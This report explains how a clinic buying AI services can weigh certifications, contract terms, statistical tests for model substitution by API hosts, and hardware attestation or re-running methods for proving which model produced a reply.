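A provider may advertise certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. *Building Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from NATA, Australia's laboratory accreditation body, describes the standard as a framework for governing AI systems that covers subjects such as risk management, transparency and accountability. A certificate shows that an auditor has examined how the company manages AI, but it doesn't show that the company's model can do a particular task, such as reading digits correctly.

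ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard from 2025, sets requirements for the organisations that issue these certificates. National bodies can accredit such certifiers, as JASANZ does in Australia and New Zealand. "Accredited certification" means that an accreditation body has assessed the certifier, and the certifier has assessed the provider's management system. The phrase can mislead buyers because neither body has necessarily tested the model.

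An accredited AI testing laboratory would be a closer equivalent of an accredited medical laboratory. ISO/IEC 17025 applies to any organisation that performs tests, so a company that tests AI systems could seek accreditation for a defined test. However, NATA still describes accreditation's role in AI as emerging. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says clients can't tell which firms can do the work. Large companies tend to call one of a few well-known firms.

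Fathom also describes a lack of common test criteria. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, always has to work out with the client what counts as good performance. This can make a test more relevant to the client, but it makes two firms' results hard to compare. If a testing firm says it is accredited, the clinic should ask for the accreditation schedule and check whether it lists a test that resembles reading referral letters.

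In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a broader assessment, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. They distinguish an audit, which examines a system's outcomes, from assurance, which also examines the process that produced them and aims to improve the system. In their framework, an outside assessor first establishes who is responsible for what, then interviews everyone from managers to users. The assessor uses evidence such as data, models and experimental results to score the process and its outcomes against a rubric of good practice, and writes a report with recommendations.

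The researchers tried the framework on two real systems: a tool that tags business documents at a large private company, and one that allocates housing assistance at a public agency. They also interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the framework is usable and can identify problems specific to a system, but they call for larger and longer studies. They designed the framework and ran both trials themselves, so the results don't show how well an independent assessor would do with it. They also don't try to prove that a better process causes better outcomes.

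The clinic could apply this framework more easily to its own pipeline than to its suppliers. An assessor needs interviews and internal records, which a large developer is unlikely to provide for one small customer.

| Arrangement | What the assessor examines | Process or outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation | A laboratory's methods, staff, equipment and records for listed tests | Competence to produce correct results, but not each result |
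| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How an organisation governs its AI | Management process |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The organisations that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 | The certifier's process |
| Tests by an AI evaluation firm | One system's behaviour, on criteria usually agreed with the client | Outputs, on the cases tested |
| Framework of Kim and colleagues | Interviews, data, models and experimental results | Process and overall outcomes, but not each output |

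The clinic could not tell from any of these arrangements whether a particular letter is correct. The tests give the best evidence about the models themselves, provided the test cases resemble the clinic's letters.

### The supplier behind the supplier

These documents usually describe one company, but several may have contributed to a model sold under a single name. In a well-documented case from March 2026, Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

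VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* explains how a developer known as Fynn found this out within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local program and saw that the model identifier in a request included "kimi-k2p5". Benzinga's *Cursor Faces Backlash* dates the discovery to 19 March. Cursor confirmed the connection to Kimi within hours, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

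On 20 March, Moonshot disclosed another company in the supply chain, saying that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from later that month, names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Cursor also named the base model in its announcement of Composer 2.5.

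Customers who selected Composer 2 received Composer 2, so this was not substitution. The origin of the base model also doesn't show that the product was poor. According to a Cursor executive, about three quarters of the computation behind Composer 2 went into Cursor's own further training. However, a customer whose policy excluded Chinese models could have broken that policy without knowing it, and a customer that had found a weakness in Kimi K2.5 would have had no reason to check Composer 2 for it.

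Customers can't count on discovering such dependencies themselves. Fynn used a kind of interception that Cursor had blocked for its previous model and soon blocked for Composer 2 as well. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found, in a 20 November joint report with the House's select committee on China, that much American use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track.

A supplier may also change its base model for reasons unrelated to quality. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor may drop Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Customers that had tested the old model would then need to test its replacement.

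### What to get in writing before signing

ISO/IEC 17025 was not written for AI contracts, but many of its rules translate well. The clinic can turn them into six requests.

1. Scope of claims. For every certificate or accuracy figure, ask which task, model version, host and type of input it covers. A figure for typed letters does not apply to handwritten ones, just as the assessment of Immensa's Nonacus test did not apply to its PerkinElmer test. Ask for the document itself and check its date.
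2. Named sub-suppliers. Ask who developed the model, whether it is built on another model, who hosts it and where else the provider may send requests. A laboratory needs its customer's approval before sending work elsewhere, and the clinic should ask for the same right.
3. Fixed model versions. Ask for a version that will stay the same, and for how long it will be available. Laboratories must record the software version of any equipment that can influence results. The equivalent here would include the model's numerical precision and the software that serves it, as well as its name.
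4. Notice of changes. Laboratories must inform customers of deviations from the contract, and must work out how a change affects a validated method. The provider should announce changes early enough for the clinic to repeat its tests. If those tests take two weeks, a week's notice is too short.
5. Logs. A laboratory's records should make it possible to repeat the work under conditions close to the original. For each request, the clinic needs the time, the request identifier, the settings, the host and the model version that answered, including after a fallback. The contract should also limit how long the provider keeps the letters, which contain medical information.
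6. The right to test. Laboratories must cooperate with customers who want to monitor their performance. The contract should allow the clinic to send test letters at any time, without warning the provider and without marking them as tests.

A sound accreditation clause in Immensa's contracts was not enough, so the clinic also needs someone to check that the provider meets each term before the first real letter goes out. Questions to providers should require evidence. UKHSA's investigators suggested that the testing programme could have asked laboratories whether they had formally applied for accreditation, instead of whether they were willing to. Similarly, the clinic will learn more by asking a provider for its last three change notices than by asking whether it informs customers of changes.

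A small clinic probably can't renegotiate a large provider's standard terms, but it can use the list to compare providers and plan its own tests to cover what the chosen provider won't promise. For example, if the provider of the transcription model won't give notice of changes, the clinic could run a fixed set of test letters through the model daily instead of monthly.

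## Testing whether an endpoint serves the model it names

A contract can oblige a provider to serve a particular model, but the clinic still needs evidence that the provider does so. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at the German security research centre CISPA collected such evidence on unofficial resellers, some of the least transparent sellers in the market. These resellers sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the developers do not offer it, and do not document where they send requests. The study excluded gateways that disclose their routing, such as OpenRouter.

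The researchers started from code published with papers at two 2024 conferences and found 21 projects that used an unofficial reseller. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the resellers' addresses, and repeated the search until it turned up no new resellers. In total they found 17 resellers, which 187 research papers had relied on. Fifteen belonged to individuals who gave no verifiable identity, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

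The audit tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, or 24 endpoints in all. Each endpoint was sent questions from LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that compares replies with those of known models and identifies the closest match. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the model advertised. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of the two charged OpenAI's full price for GPT-5.

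Zhang and colleagues also compared accuracy on 1,273 medical exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through each reseller. Yet all three resellers passed the fingerprint check for this model, so checking only the model's identity would have missed one of the worst failures in the study. The researchers suggest that wrong settings, shortened inputs or hidden changes to the questions may explain the drop in accuracy.

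The fingerprint results are strong evidence of substitution, but not proof. When the researchers tried LLMmap on endpoints whose model they knew, it wrongly failed 3% of the honest ones and passed 5% of the substitutes. At that rate, fewer than one of the 11 failures would be a false alarm. But the trial covered only three honest endpoints and three substitutions, so the tool could do worse on other models. In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one on sale, which is odd for a seller trying to cut costs. Only the resellers know which models answered and why. The results also cover only three resellers between September and December 2025, and the researchers do not extend them to the other 14.

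Commercial gateways vary widely too. Lin and colleagues sent 55 questions, five times each, to ten gateways. For each model, they trained a classifier on replies from the developer's own service, using features such as correctness, length and the number of reasoning steps. The classifier identified 97.09% of official GPT-5 replies as GPT-5. Across the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13.09% to 97.09%. A low share may mean the gateway sends some requests to another model, though its own instructions or settings could also lower the share. One gateway scored at least 90% on both GPT-4o and GPT-5 but charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied, so the clinic should also check its bills.

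### Comparing two sets of replies

Fingerprinting looks for the closest match among many known models, but the clinic usually needs to know only whether an endpoint behaves like the one model the clinic ordered. It can test this by comparing the endpoint's replies with those from a reference copy, a copy of the model that it has good reason to trust. For an open-weight model, the clinic could run the reference copy itself from the developer's published weights.

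The null hypothesis is that the endpoint gives every reply with the same probability as the model it names. A statistical test flags the endpoint if the two sets of replies differ by more than chance would explain. The test's false-alarm rate is the share of endpoints serving the named model that it wrongly flags, and its power is the share of other endpoints that it correctly flags. Researchers usually set the false-alarm rate at 5%.

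Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind that needs only text.

1. Choose the prompts. The researchers used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked for a continuation of up to 50 tokens.
2. Collect about ten replies per prompt from the endpoint and ten from the reference copy, or 250 from each.
3. Take every pair of replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
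4. Average these counts for pairs within the endpoint's replies (*A*), pairs within the reference replies (*B*), and pairs with one reply from each (*C*). The test statistic is *A* + *B* − 2*C*.
5. Estimate how large the statistic gets by chance, for example by repeatedly shuffling which replies belong to which set. Flag the endpoint if the real value is larger than 95% of the chance values.

Suppose two endpoint replies agree at 12 of the 50 positions on average, as do two reference replies, but an endpoint reply and a reference reply agree at only 9. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sources run the same model, all three averages should be close to 12 and the statistic close to zero.

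In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compression and watermarking (hidden patterns that let a provider recognise its own text). Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than $1 each, and flagged 11. The outputs of some of these differed more from those of Meta's published weights than an entirely different model's outputs would have.

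Later results on compressed copies are less encouraging. Cai and colleagues found that the test's power stayed below 20% for smaller models, even when an 8-bit copy wrote every reply. Its power was higher for larger models but fell to about 5%, no better than chance, when the compressed copy wrote only a fifth of the replies. They also trained text classifiers to tell compressed copies from originals, but these were right only about half the time.

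Compression that is hard to detect may do little harm, but the clinic can't assume this and should measure the effect on its own letters. In the same study, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. But the smaller Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics test when compressed.

### Ranking each reply

Model equality testing needs several replies to the same prompt, and a provider might notice the repetition. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending each prompt to the endpoint only once. The researchers used 100 prompts from real conversations and generated 100 replies to each with the reference copy, so an audit takes 100 paid queries and 10,000 local replies.

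The reference model orders all possible next tokens from most to least probable. The test finds the position of each token of a reply in this order and averages the logarithms of these positions, so a reply with many improbable tokens gets a high score. The test then ranks the endpoint's reply among the 100 reference replies to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the endpoint runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so about ten of the 100 ranks should fall in each tenth of the scale. If it runs a different model, the ranks will tend to bunch together. To measure the bunching, the test sorts the *n* ranks from smallest to largest, writes *r*<sub>*i*</sub> for the *i*-th, and calculates

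*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + the sum over all *i* of ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*<sub>*i*</sub>)².

The formula compares the ranks with ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. Four perfectly even ranks (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give an *ω*² of 0.02, while ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give 0.62.

Zhu and colleagues measured how well a test detected compressed copies of three models. They varied the share of requests answered by the compressed copy from zero to 100% and averaged the test's power over that range.

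| Compressed copy | Rank-based test | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |

Both tests often detect 4-bit copies but mostly miss 8-bit ones. If a host served an 8-bit copy under a contract that specifies full precision, the clinic probably couldn't prove it from the replies alone.

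### Why honest hosts fail these tests

Both tests compare the endpoint with a single reference set-up, but honest hosts run the same model in many ways. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts at temperature zero to several hosts and to their own local copies of two models. The hosts' outputs never matched the local ones exactly.

A change of hardware can raise the false-alarm rate. When Zhu and colleagues ran three models on a different graphics chip from the reference copy, model equality testing flagged them in 8% to 14% of trials and the rank-based test in 6% to 9%. Formatting differences can have a larger effect. Model equality testing flagged one Mistral endpoint in every trial because the host left out the space at the start of each reply. After the researchers restored it, the rate fell to 21%.

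Hidden instructions cause the most trouble for these tests, because they can lead a test to flag an endpoint that serves the model it names. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the input token counts reported by 75 OpenRouter endpoints with the counts that each model's official format should produce. The counts differed at 44% of the endpoints, some of which added hidden instructions to the customer's prompt. The paper then tested five open-weight models with and without an added system prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. The added prompt was a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Model equality testing flagged 10 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt, including three of the five with the single space. The rank-based test flagged 8 of the 15.

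The tests correctly detected that the added text had changed the replies, but an operator who took this as proof of substitution would have accused an honest host. Suppose that 10 of 100 endpoints serve the wrong model, and a test with 77% power flags about 8 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test also flags 4 or 5 of the 90 honest endpoints, so most flags are correct. At 67%, it flags about 60 of them, and only about one flag in nine is correct.

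A fairer null hypothesis is that the endpoint runs the named model in any legitimate set-up. Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis because it covers many possible distributions of replies. The operator has to decide what counts as legitimate. The clinic might accept different chips and small differences in wording, but not hidden instructions for the summary model to be brief.

A test of the wider hypothesis will miss more substitutions, because its threshold must be high enough to avoid flagging even the most unusual legitimate set-up.

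### Counting replies that remain unusual

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), published by the company TokenRhythm in October, introduces a test for this wider hypothesis. The test relies on the fact that legitimate changes, such as a different temperature or system prompt, usually shift all the replies together, while partial substitution, such as another model answering one request in ten, produces a few replies that stand out from the rest.

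The operator sends each prompt once and runs the returned text through its own copy of the named model. For every token, the model gives a probability *q*, and the token's surprisal is −log *q*, which is large for improbable tokens. The model's probabilities also determine the surprisal to expect on average at that position, *H*, and its variance, *V*. The score for a whole reply is

*z* = (sum of surprisals − sum of *H*) / √(sum of *V*).

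A score near zero means the reply is about as surprising as the model's own replies usually are, and a score above 3 means it is far more surprising.

The test next looks for the single temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the shift caused by a host's settings. The test then counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the researchers generated replies under 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups, with different temperatures, repetition penalties, default instructions and levels of compression. For each set-up, they found the count that only 5% of audits of an honest endpoint would exceed, and they used the highest of these counts as the threshold. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7, so the test would flag an endpoint with 8 such replies out of 200.

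Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that they classed as honest based on documentation and a short check of the settings. None had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. When the researchers left repetition penalties out of the range of set-ups, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits, because the developer applies such a penalty.

They also simulated providers that sent 10% of requests to another model. They tried 16 combinations of named model, substitute and reply length, and in 13 of them an audit of 200 requests detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes of scoring on one GPU. The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the named model. In one experiment with that substitute and long replies, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even when the audit used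 400 requests and a quarter of them were substituted.

API-TAIL counts 8-bit and 4-bit weights as legitimate set-ups, so it isn't designed to detect compression. As a result, endpoints that served 4-bit weights passed most audits with short replies. A clinic that pays for 16-bit weights could exclude compressed set-ups from the legitimate ones, but it would have to measure how well the narrower test works. API-TAIL can also flag a host that serves the right model with added instructions. In 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, it flagged an endpoint whose documentation mentions a system prompt.

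### Comparing which tools a model chooses

Wang and colleagues' own test, AgentProv, examines how a model chooses between tools, a behaviour that added instructions affect less. Tools are outside programs, such as calendars or email services, that many models can call. When several tools would do the job equally well, different models tend to prefer different ones. AgentProv presents 20 such situations, 50 times each, to the endpoint and to the reference copy. It shuffles the order of the tools and keeps their descriptions similar in length and structure, so that the choice depends mainly on the model.

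The test compares how often the reference copy and the endpoint pick each tool. Suppose the reference copy chooses three email tools 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the endpoint chooses them 40%, 50% and 10%. The squared differences add up to 0.2² + 0.2² + 0² = 0.08. AgentProv combines these sums across all 20 situations, then shuffles the results between the two sources to see how large a difference chance would produce.

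The full audit takes 1,000 queries and costs less than $1 per endpoint. It distinguished all 630 pairs formed from 36 open-weight models and never flagged a model compared with itself. Each pair consisted of separately released models, so this does not show that the test can detect a compressed copy of the same model. In the experiment with added system prompts, AgentProv flagged one of the 15 combinations, while model equality testing flagged 10 and the rank-based test flagged 8.

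The reported false-alarm rates come from different models and conditions, so only rates in the same row of this table can be compared fairly. A dash means the researchers give no comparable figure.

| How the honest endpoint differed from the reference | Model equality testing | Rank-based test | API-TAIL | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (36 models) | 0% | 6% | – | 0% |
| Different chip (3 models) | 8–14% | 6–9% | – | – |
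| Added system prompt (15 combinations) | 67% | 53% | – | 7% |
| Unknown settings (26 real endpoints, short replies, highest rate) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 3.5% | – |

The last row's low false-alarm figures for the two older tests are misleading, because a test that never flags anything has no false alarms. Mei and colleagues had recalibrated both tests to accept the same legitimate set-ups as API-TAIL, and afterwards neither detected any of the 10% substitution in the main comparison. Each team also compared its own method with versions of rival tests that it had set up itself, so an independent comparison might show smaller gaps.

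The tests often disagree on real endpoints. Wang and colleagues applied three of them to nine OpenRouter endpoints. AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test two, and model equality testing one. AgentProv's higher acceptance rate looks justified in some cases, because four of the seven showed signs of hidden instructions. But nobody outside the hosts knows which models were running, so the researchers cannot tell which test was right.

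The clinic should therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate. It can compare the reported input token count with its own, since a constant surplus suggests hidden instructions. It can also ask the host about precision, default settings and added text, then repeat the test with a reference copy set up the same way. If the difference remains, the clinic should run some of its own letters through both the endpoint and the reference copy and check whether their errors differ too.

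### When only some requests go elsewhere

Suppose a host sends 10% of the clinic's extraction requests to a cheaper model. That affects about 1,000 of the 10,000 letters each month. The chance that at least one of *n* test requests reaches the cheaper model is

1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>.

With only 22 requests, the clinic would have a 90% chance of getting at least one reply from the substitute, but it would still have to recognise that reply. It would expect about two such replies, and both might be good extractions. The genuine model also writes an odd reply now and then, so an odd reply would not be proof of a substitution.

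In API-TAIL's experiments, detecting the substitute took far more than the 22 requests in the first calculation. Out of 200 requests, about 20 would go to the substitute. With the threshold of 7, the test flags the endpoint only if at least eight replies look unusual. If none of the genuine replies did, eight of the 20 substituted ones would have to. When the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B and replies were short, the test succeeded in only 33% of audits with 200 requests. With 400 requests it succeeded in 62%, still well below the 90% that the first calculation seemed to give.

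Tests that compare overall proportions lose more power when another model answers only some of the requests. In the example with three email tools, the reference copy's shares were 60%, 30% and 10%, and the other model's were 40%, 50% and 10%. If the other model answers only 10% of requests, the endpoint's shares become 58%, 32% and 10%. The differences from the reference shares are then a tenth as large, so the sum of their squares falls from 0.08 to 0.0008. The clinic would need roughly a hundred times as many queries for the same chance of detection.

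Wang and colleagues confirmed that mixing weakens their test, AgentProv. It detected GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-4o when the substitute answered 60% of requests, but missed it at 50%. A provider could therefore divert a large share of traffic and still pass. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proposes a small pilot test to estimate how many queries a full audit will need. The same replies then help estimate the share of requests the gateway diverts. The clinic could use the pilot to judge in advance whether it could afford a meaningful audit.

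Before any such test, the clinic should set its gateway to send all requests to one host. Otherwise, if one bad host handled a tenth of the test requests, it would look as if every host were substituting another model for some requests. A result for one host would also not show whether a backup that takes over during an outage serves the right model.

### The need for a reference copy

All four tests need a trusted reference copy, which is their main limit. The rank-based test and API-TAIL also need the model's probabilities for every token, so in practice the operator needs the weights. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, the weights alone take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The clinic could rent a suitable machine for the audit, but someone would have to set it up correctly, because a mistake in the reference copy would make an honest host look dishonest.

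The clinic can't download a closed model's weights, but if it buys the model through a gateway, model equality testing and AgentProv can still work with the developer's own service as the reference. Wang and colleagues did this with nine OpenAI models and found that OpenRouter's versions all matched the official ones. The clinic would need accounts with both the gateway and the developer, and would pay for queries to each.

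An official service is a weaker reference than a local copy because it can change over time. If the gateway and the developer update at different times, a test could flag an honest gateway. The clinic should therefore collect both sets of replies over the same period and repeat any test the gateway fails.

If the clinic buys a closed model directly from its developer, it usually has no independent copy to compare against. Comparing the endpoint's current replies with its past ones can reveal only drift. A developer can help customers of other hosts by publishing reference results, as Moonshot AI does for its Kimi models. Trusted hardware could provide evidence without a reference copy, but only if the provider offers it.

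The tests also send only text, whereas the clinic's transcription model reads scanned letters. A host that shrank the images before passing them to the model could pass every test here and still make a handwritten dose unreadable. The clinic needs test letters with known answers to find such faults, just as the medical questions exposed the resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Finally, an audit depends on the provider treating test queries like any others. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise test questions and answer them with the genuine model while using a cheaper one for everything else. Fixed, public questions are the easiest to recognise. Partly for this reason, Zhu and colleagues use ordinary user prompts, and Wang and colleagues recommend keeping some test questions private and replacing them regularly.

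## Hardware and cryptographic proof of which model ran

When test queries can't settle which model an endpoint serves, the clinic can look for a host that offers proof. Evidence can come from a processor that reports what it is running, from re-running the same request on a trusted copy of the model, or from a mathematical proof. A signed receipt is not enough because, as *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out, it comes from the party the customer wants to check.

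### How attestation works

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software and model it is running. It requires a processor that runs programs in a sealed-off area called a trusted execution environment. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation. This protects the data and code even if an attacker controls the operating system outside the sealed-off area.

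Isolation alone doesn't let the clinic verify which program is running inside. Tinfoil, a company that hosts open-weight models, documents its start-up sequence in *Attestation architecture*. The steps below combine that sequence with the connection checks that other sources describe.

1. The processor measures the software. As the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the firmware and the core of the operating system. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the original changes. The start-up software then checks the configuration file against a hash that the processor has also measured.
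2. The machine checks the weights. Servers usually load weights from disk after start-up, so ordinary attestation misses them. Tinfoil puts a single hash for the whole set of weights in the measured configuration, and the operating system checks every disk read against it.
3. The processor signs the measurements with a key that the chip maker vouches for.
4. The signed statement also covers the connection. The clinic sends a fresh random number, and the program inside the protected area creates an encryption key. The statement includes both.
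5. The clinic's software checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values it expects. It sends the letter only if they match, and encrypts it so that only the protected program can read it.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on protecting gateways, explains why the connection matters. A host could present an old attestation if there were no random number. Without the key, it could present an honest machine's attestation while sending the clinic's letters to a different machine.

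Large models also need a protected graphics chip (GPU). Cai and colleagues combined a protected central processor with Nvidia's protection for GPUs, which encrypts traffic between the two chips.

For an open-weight model, anyone can download the published weights and calculate the expected hash. For a secret model, Cai and colleagues suggest checking that the model's name always comes with the same hash. That would reveal any change to the weights, but the clinic would still have to trust the developer that the hash belongs to the advertised model.

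### What it costs

Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 GPU with and without protection.

| Measure | Requests at once | Protected | Unprotected | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for first token | 1 | 71 ms | 65 ms | 9.2% |
| Wait for first token | 64 | 79 ms | 68 ms | 16.2% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 99 | 117 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 943 | 971 | 2.9% |

They consider the last row the most important to providers, who serve many customers at once and charge by the token. They conclude that protected hardware is the most robust defence against substitution and that the main obstacle is getting providers to adopt it. In a later abstract, Cai and colleagues go further and call methods that rely on software alone fundamentally unreliable.

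Other measurements of the overhead are mostly similar. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, puts it below 7% for most queries on the H100's generation of chips, and near zero for larger models and longer texts. Tinfoil (2026) reports a higher overhead of 33% to 38% for a model with about 744 billion parameters on eight GPUs. That test also ran software for inspecting the model's internal activity, and Tinfoil describes the result as higher than usual.

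### What a valid attestation can miss

An attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is harmless. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* adds that a measurement is useful only if someone has audited the source code and can rebuild the same program from it.

*Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that rechecks providers' attestations every day, gives an example from May 2026. Models hosted by Phala and sold through the gateway RedPill ran on a development version of the operating system that let the operator log in with full control. The attestation recorded this version correctly, so a customer who checked only the signature would have missed the problem.

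The registry also records that on 5 May, a client program that checks the attestations of another host, NEAR AI, requested DeepSeek-V3.1 and got Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The program caught the switch because it also compared the responding model's name with the one it had requested. The clinic's software should do the same and refuse to send letters if any check fails.

Attestation also requires the clinic to trust the chip maker instead of the host. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on protected processors, so the guarantee is weaker against a host that would tamper with its own machines.

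### Who offered attested inference in 2026

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice as providers that use protected hardware to stand out from competitors. Tinfoil and Chutes also offer it. These providers mostly serve open-weight models, some of them very large. For example, Phala's *Private Inference* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Chutes' *Private inference* lists a protected version of Kimi K3 that can read images, which the clinic's transcription model must also do.

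Developers of closed models have moved more slowly. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that in September Cohere added protected hardware to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate installation. Cohere also plans to publish the serving software so that outside auditors can check it. An operator that instead runs an open-weight model on rented machines can use Google Cloud software to set up an attested connection to its own server.

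Most of these services advertise privacy, so the clinic should ask whether the attestation covers the weights as well as the software. Tinfoil (2026) said in February that it had seen no other provider let customers verify the weights on each request. Tinfoil benefits from this claim, but the clinic can easily ask any supplier whether it offers this.

The clinic should also ask who checks the evidence. Chutes warns its customers that correctly formatted evidence has not necessarily passed a cryptographic check. NEAR AI now sends its evidence to a verification service run by Intel, so customers no longer depend on NEAR AI's own verdict. In the registry's May snapshot, only one of 22 entries passed every automated check. Some of the others failed for mundane reasons, such as a timeout or a model that was no longer available.

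### Re-running a sample of requests

If the clinic buys an open-weight model from a host without protected hardware, it can keep the host's replies and check a sample of them against its own copy of the model. It can choose the sample after the replies arrive, so the host can't treat the sampled requests differently.

Checking which model ran by generating each reply again and comparing the text rarely works, because rounding differences make hosted models' output vary even at temperature zero. *MarginGate* (2026) measured how often changing only the batch size altered the next token when all the earlier text was the same. The rate was 0.32% to 0.59% for two small Llama models. At 0.5% per token, a 300-token summary would match exactly only about 22% of the time (0.995<sup>300</sup>).

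*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lists further causes, including different GPUs and software versions. Some models also send each token to only a few of their internal parts, called experts, and the choice of experts can depend on other customers' requests in the same batch. Exact matching can work if the host and the verifier use identical hardware and software that gives the same result at every batch size, but few customers could insist on that.

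Practical methods therefore run the host's finished reply through the trusted copy. At each position, the copy receives the same preceding text as the host's model did, so one changed word doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. This is also faster than generating a new reply, because the copy can process all the tokens at once.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values as computed by the host and by a verifier. Once every 32 tokens, the host records the 128 largest values in the last layer and compresses them into 258 bytes. The verifier calculates the same values with its own copy of the model. The method uses the largest values because rounding disturbs them less. Computers store each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. A reply fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or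 if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents match.

In tests of TOPLOC on four models, honest replies never had more than 28 mismatched exponents, even when the host and verifier used different GPUs or software. Replies from the wrong model had at least 125, and replies written under a hidden system prompt had at least 67. TOPLOC produced no false positives or false negatives. However, the researchers chose its thresholds after analysing error statistics from these experiments, so its error rate on new hardware could be higher. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model was also small.

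A dishonest host could still get around TOPLOC by writing the reply with a cheap model and then running the finished text through the genuine one to produce the right internal values. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, closes this gap by checking how the host chose each token. Software normally makes these choices with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the verifier knows the seed, it can recreate the same random numbers. It then scores every possible token *t* as

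score(*t*) = *ℓ*(*t*) + *T* × *g*(*t*),

where *ℓ*(*t*) is the model's own score for the token, *T* is the temperature and *g*(*t*) is the random number. The token with the highest score should be the one in the reply. If it isn't, the verifier records how far the host's token fell short. Suppose the trusted copy scores "daily" at 12.40 and the host wrote "once", which scores 12.37. The gap of 0.03 could easily come from rounding, but a gap of 3 probably could not. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest hosts.

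The researchers tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models. The table shows how well the method separated honest output from altered output while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest batches. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit working memory | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
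| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the host, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change. Karvonen and colleagues also report detecting 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, which would be about ten of the clinic's summaries. The statistical identity tests that use only output text mostly missed 8-bit copies.

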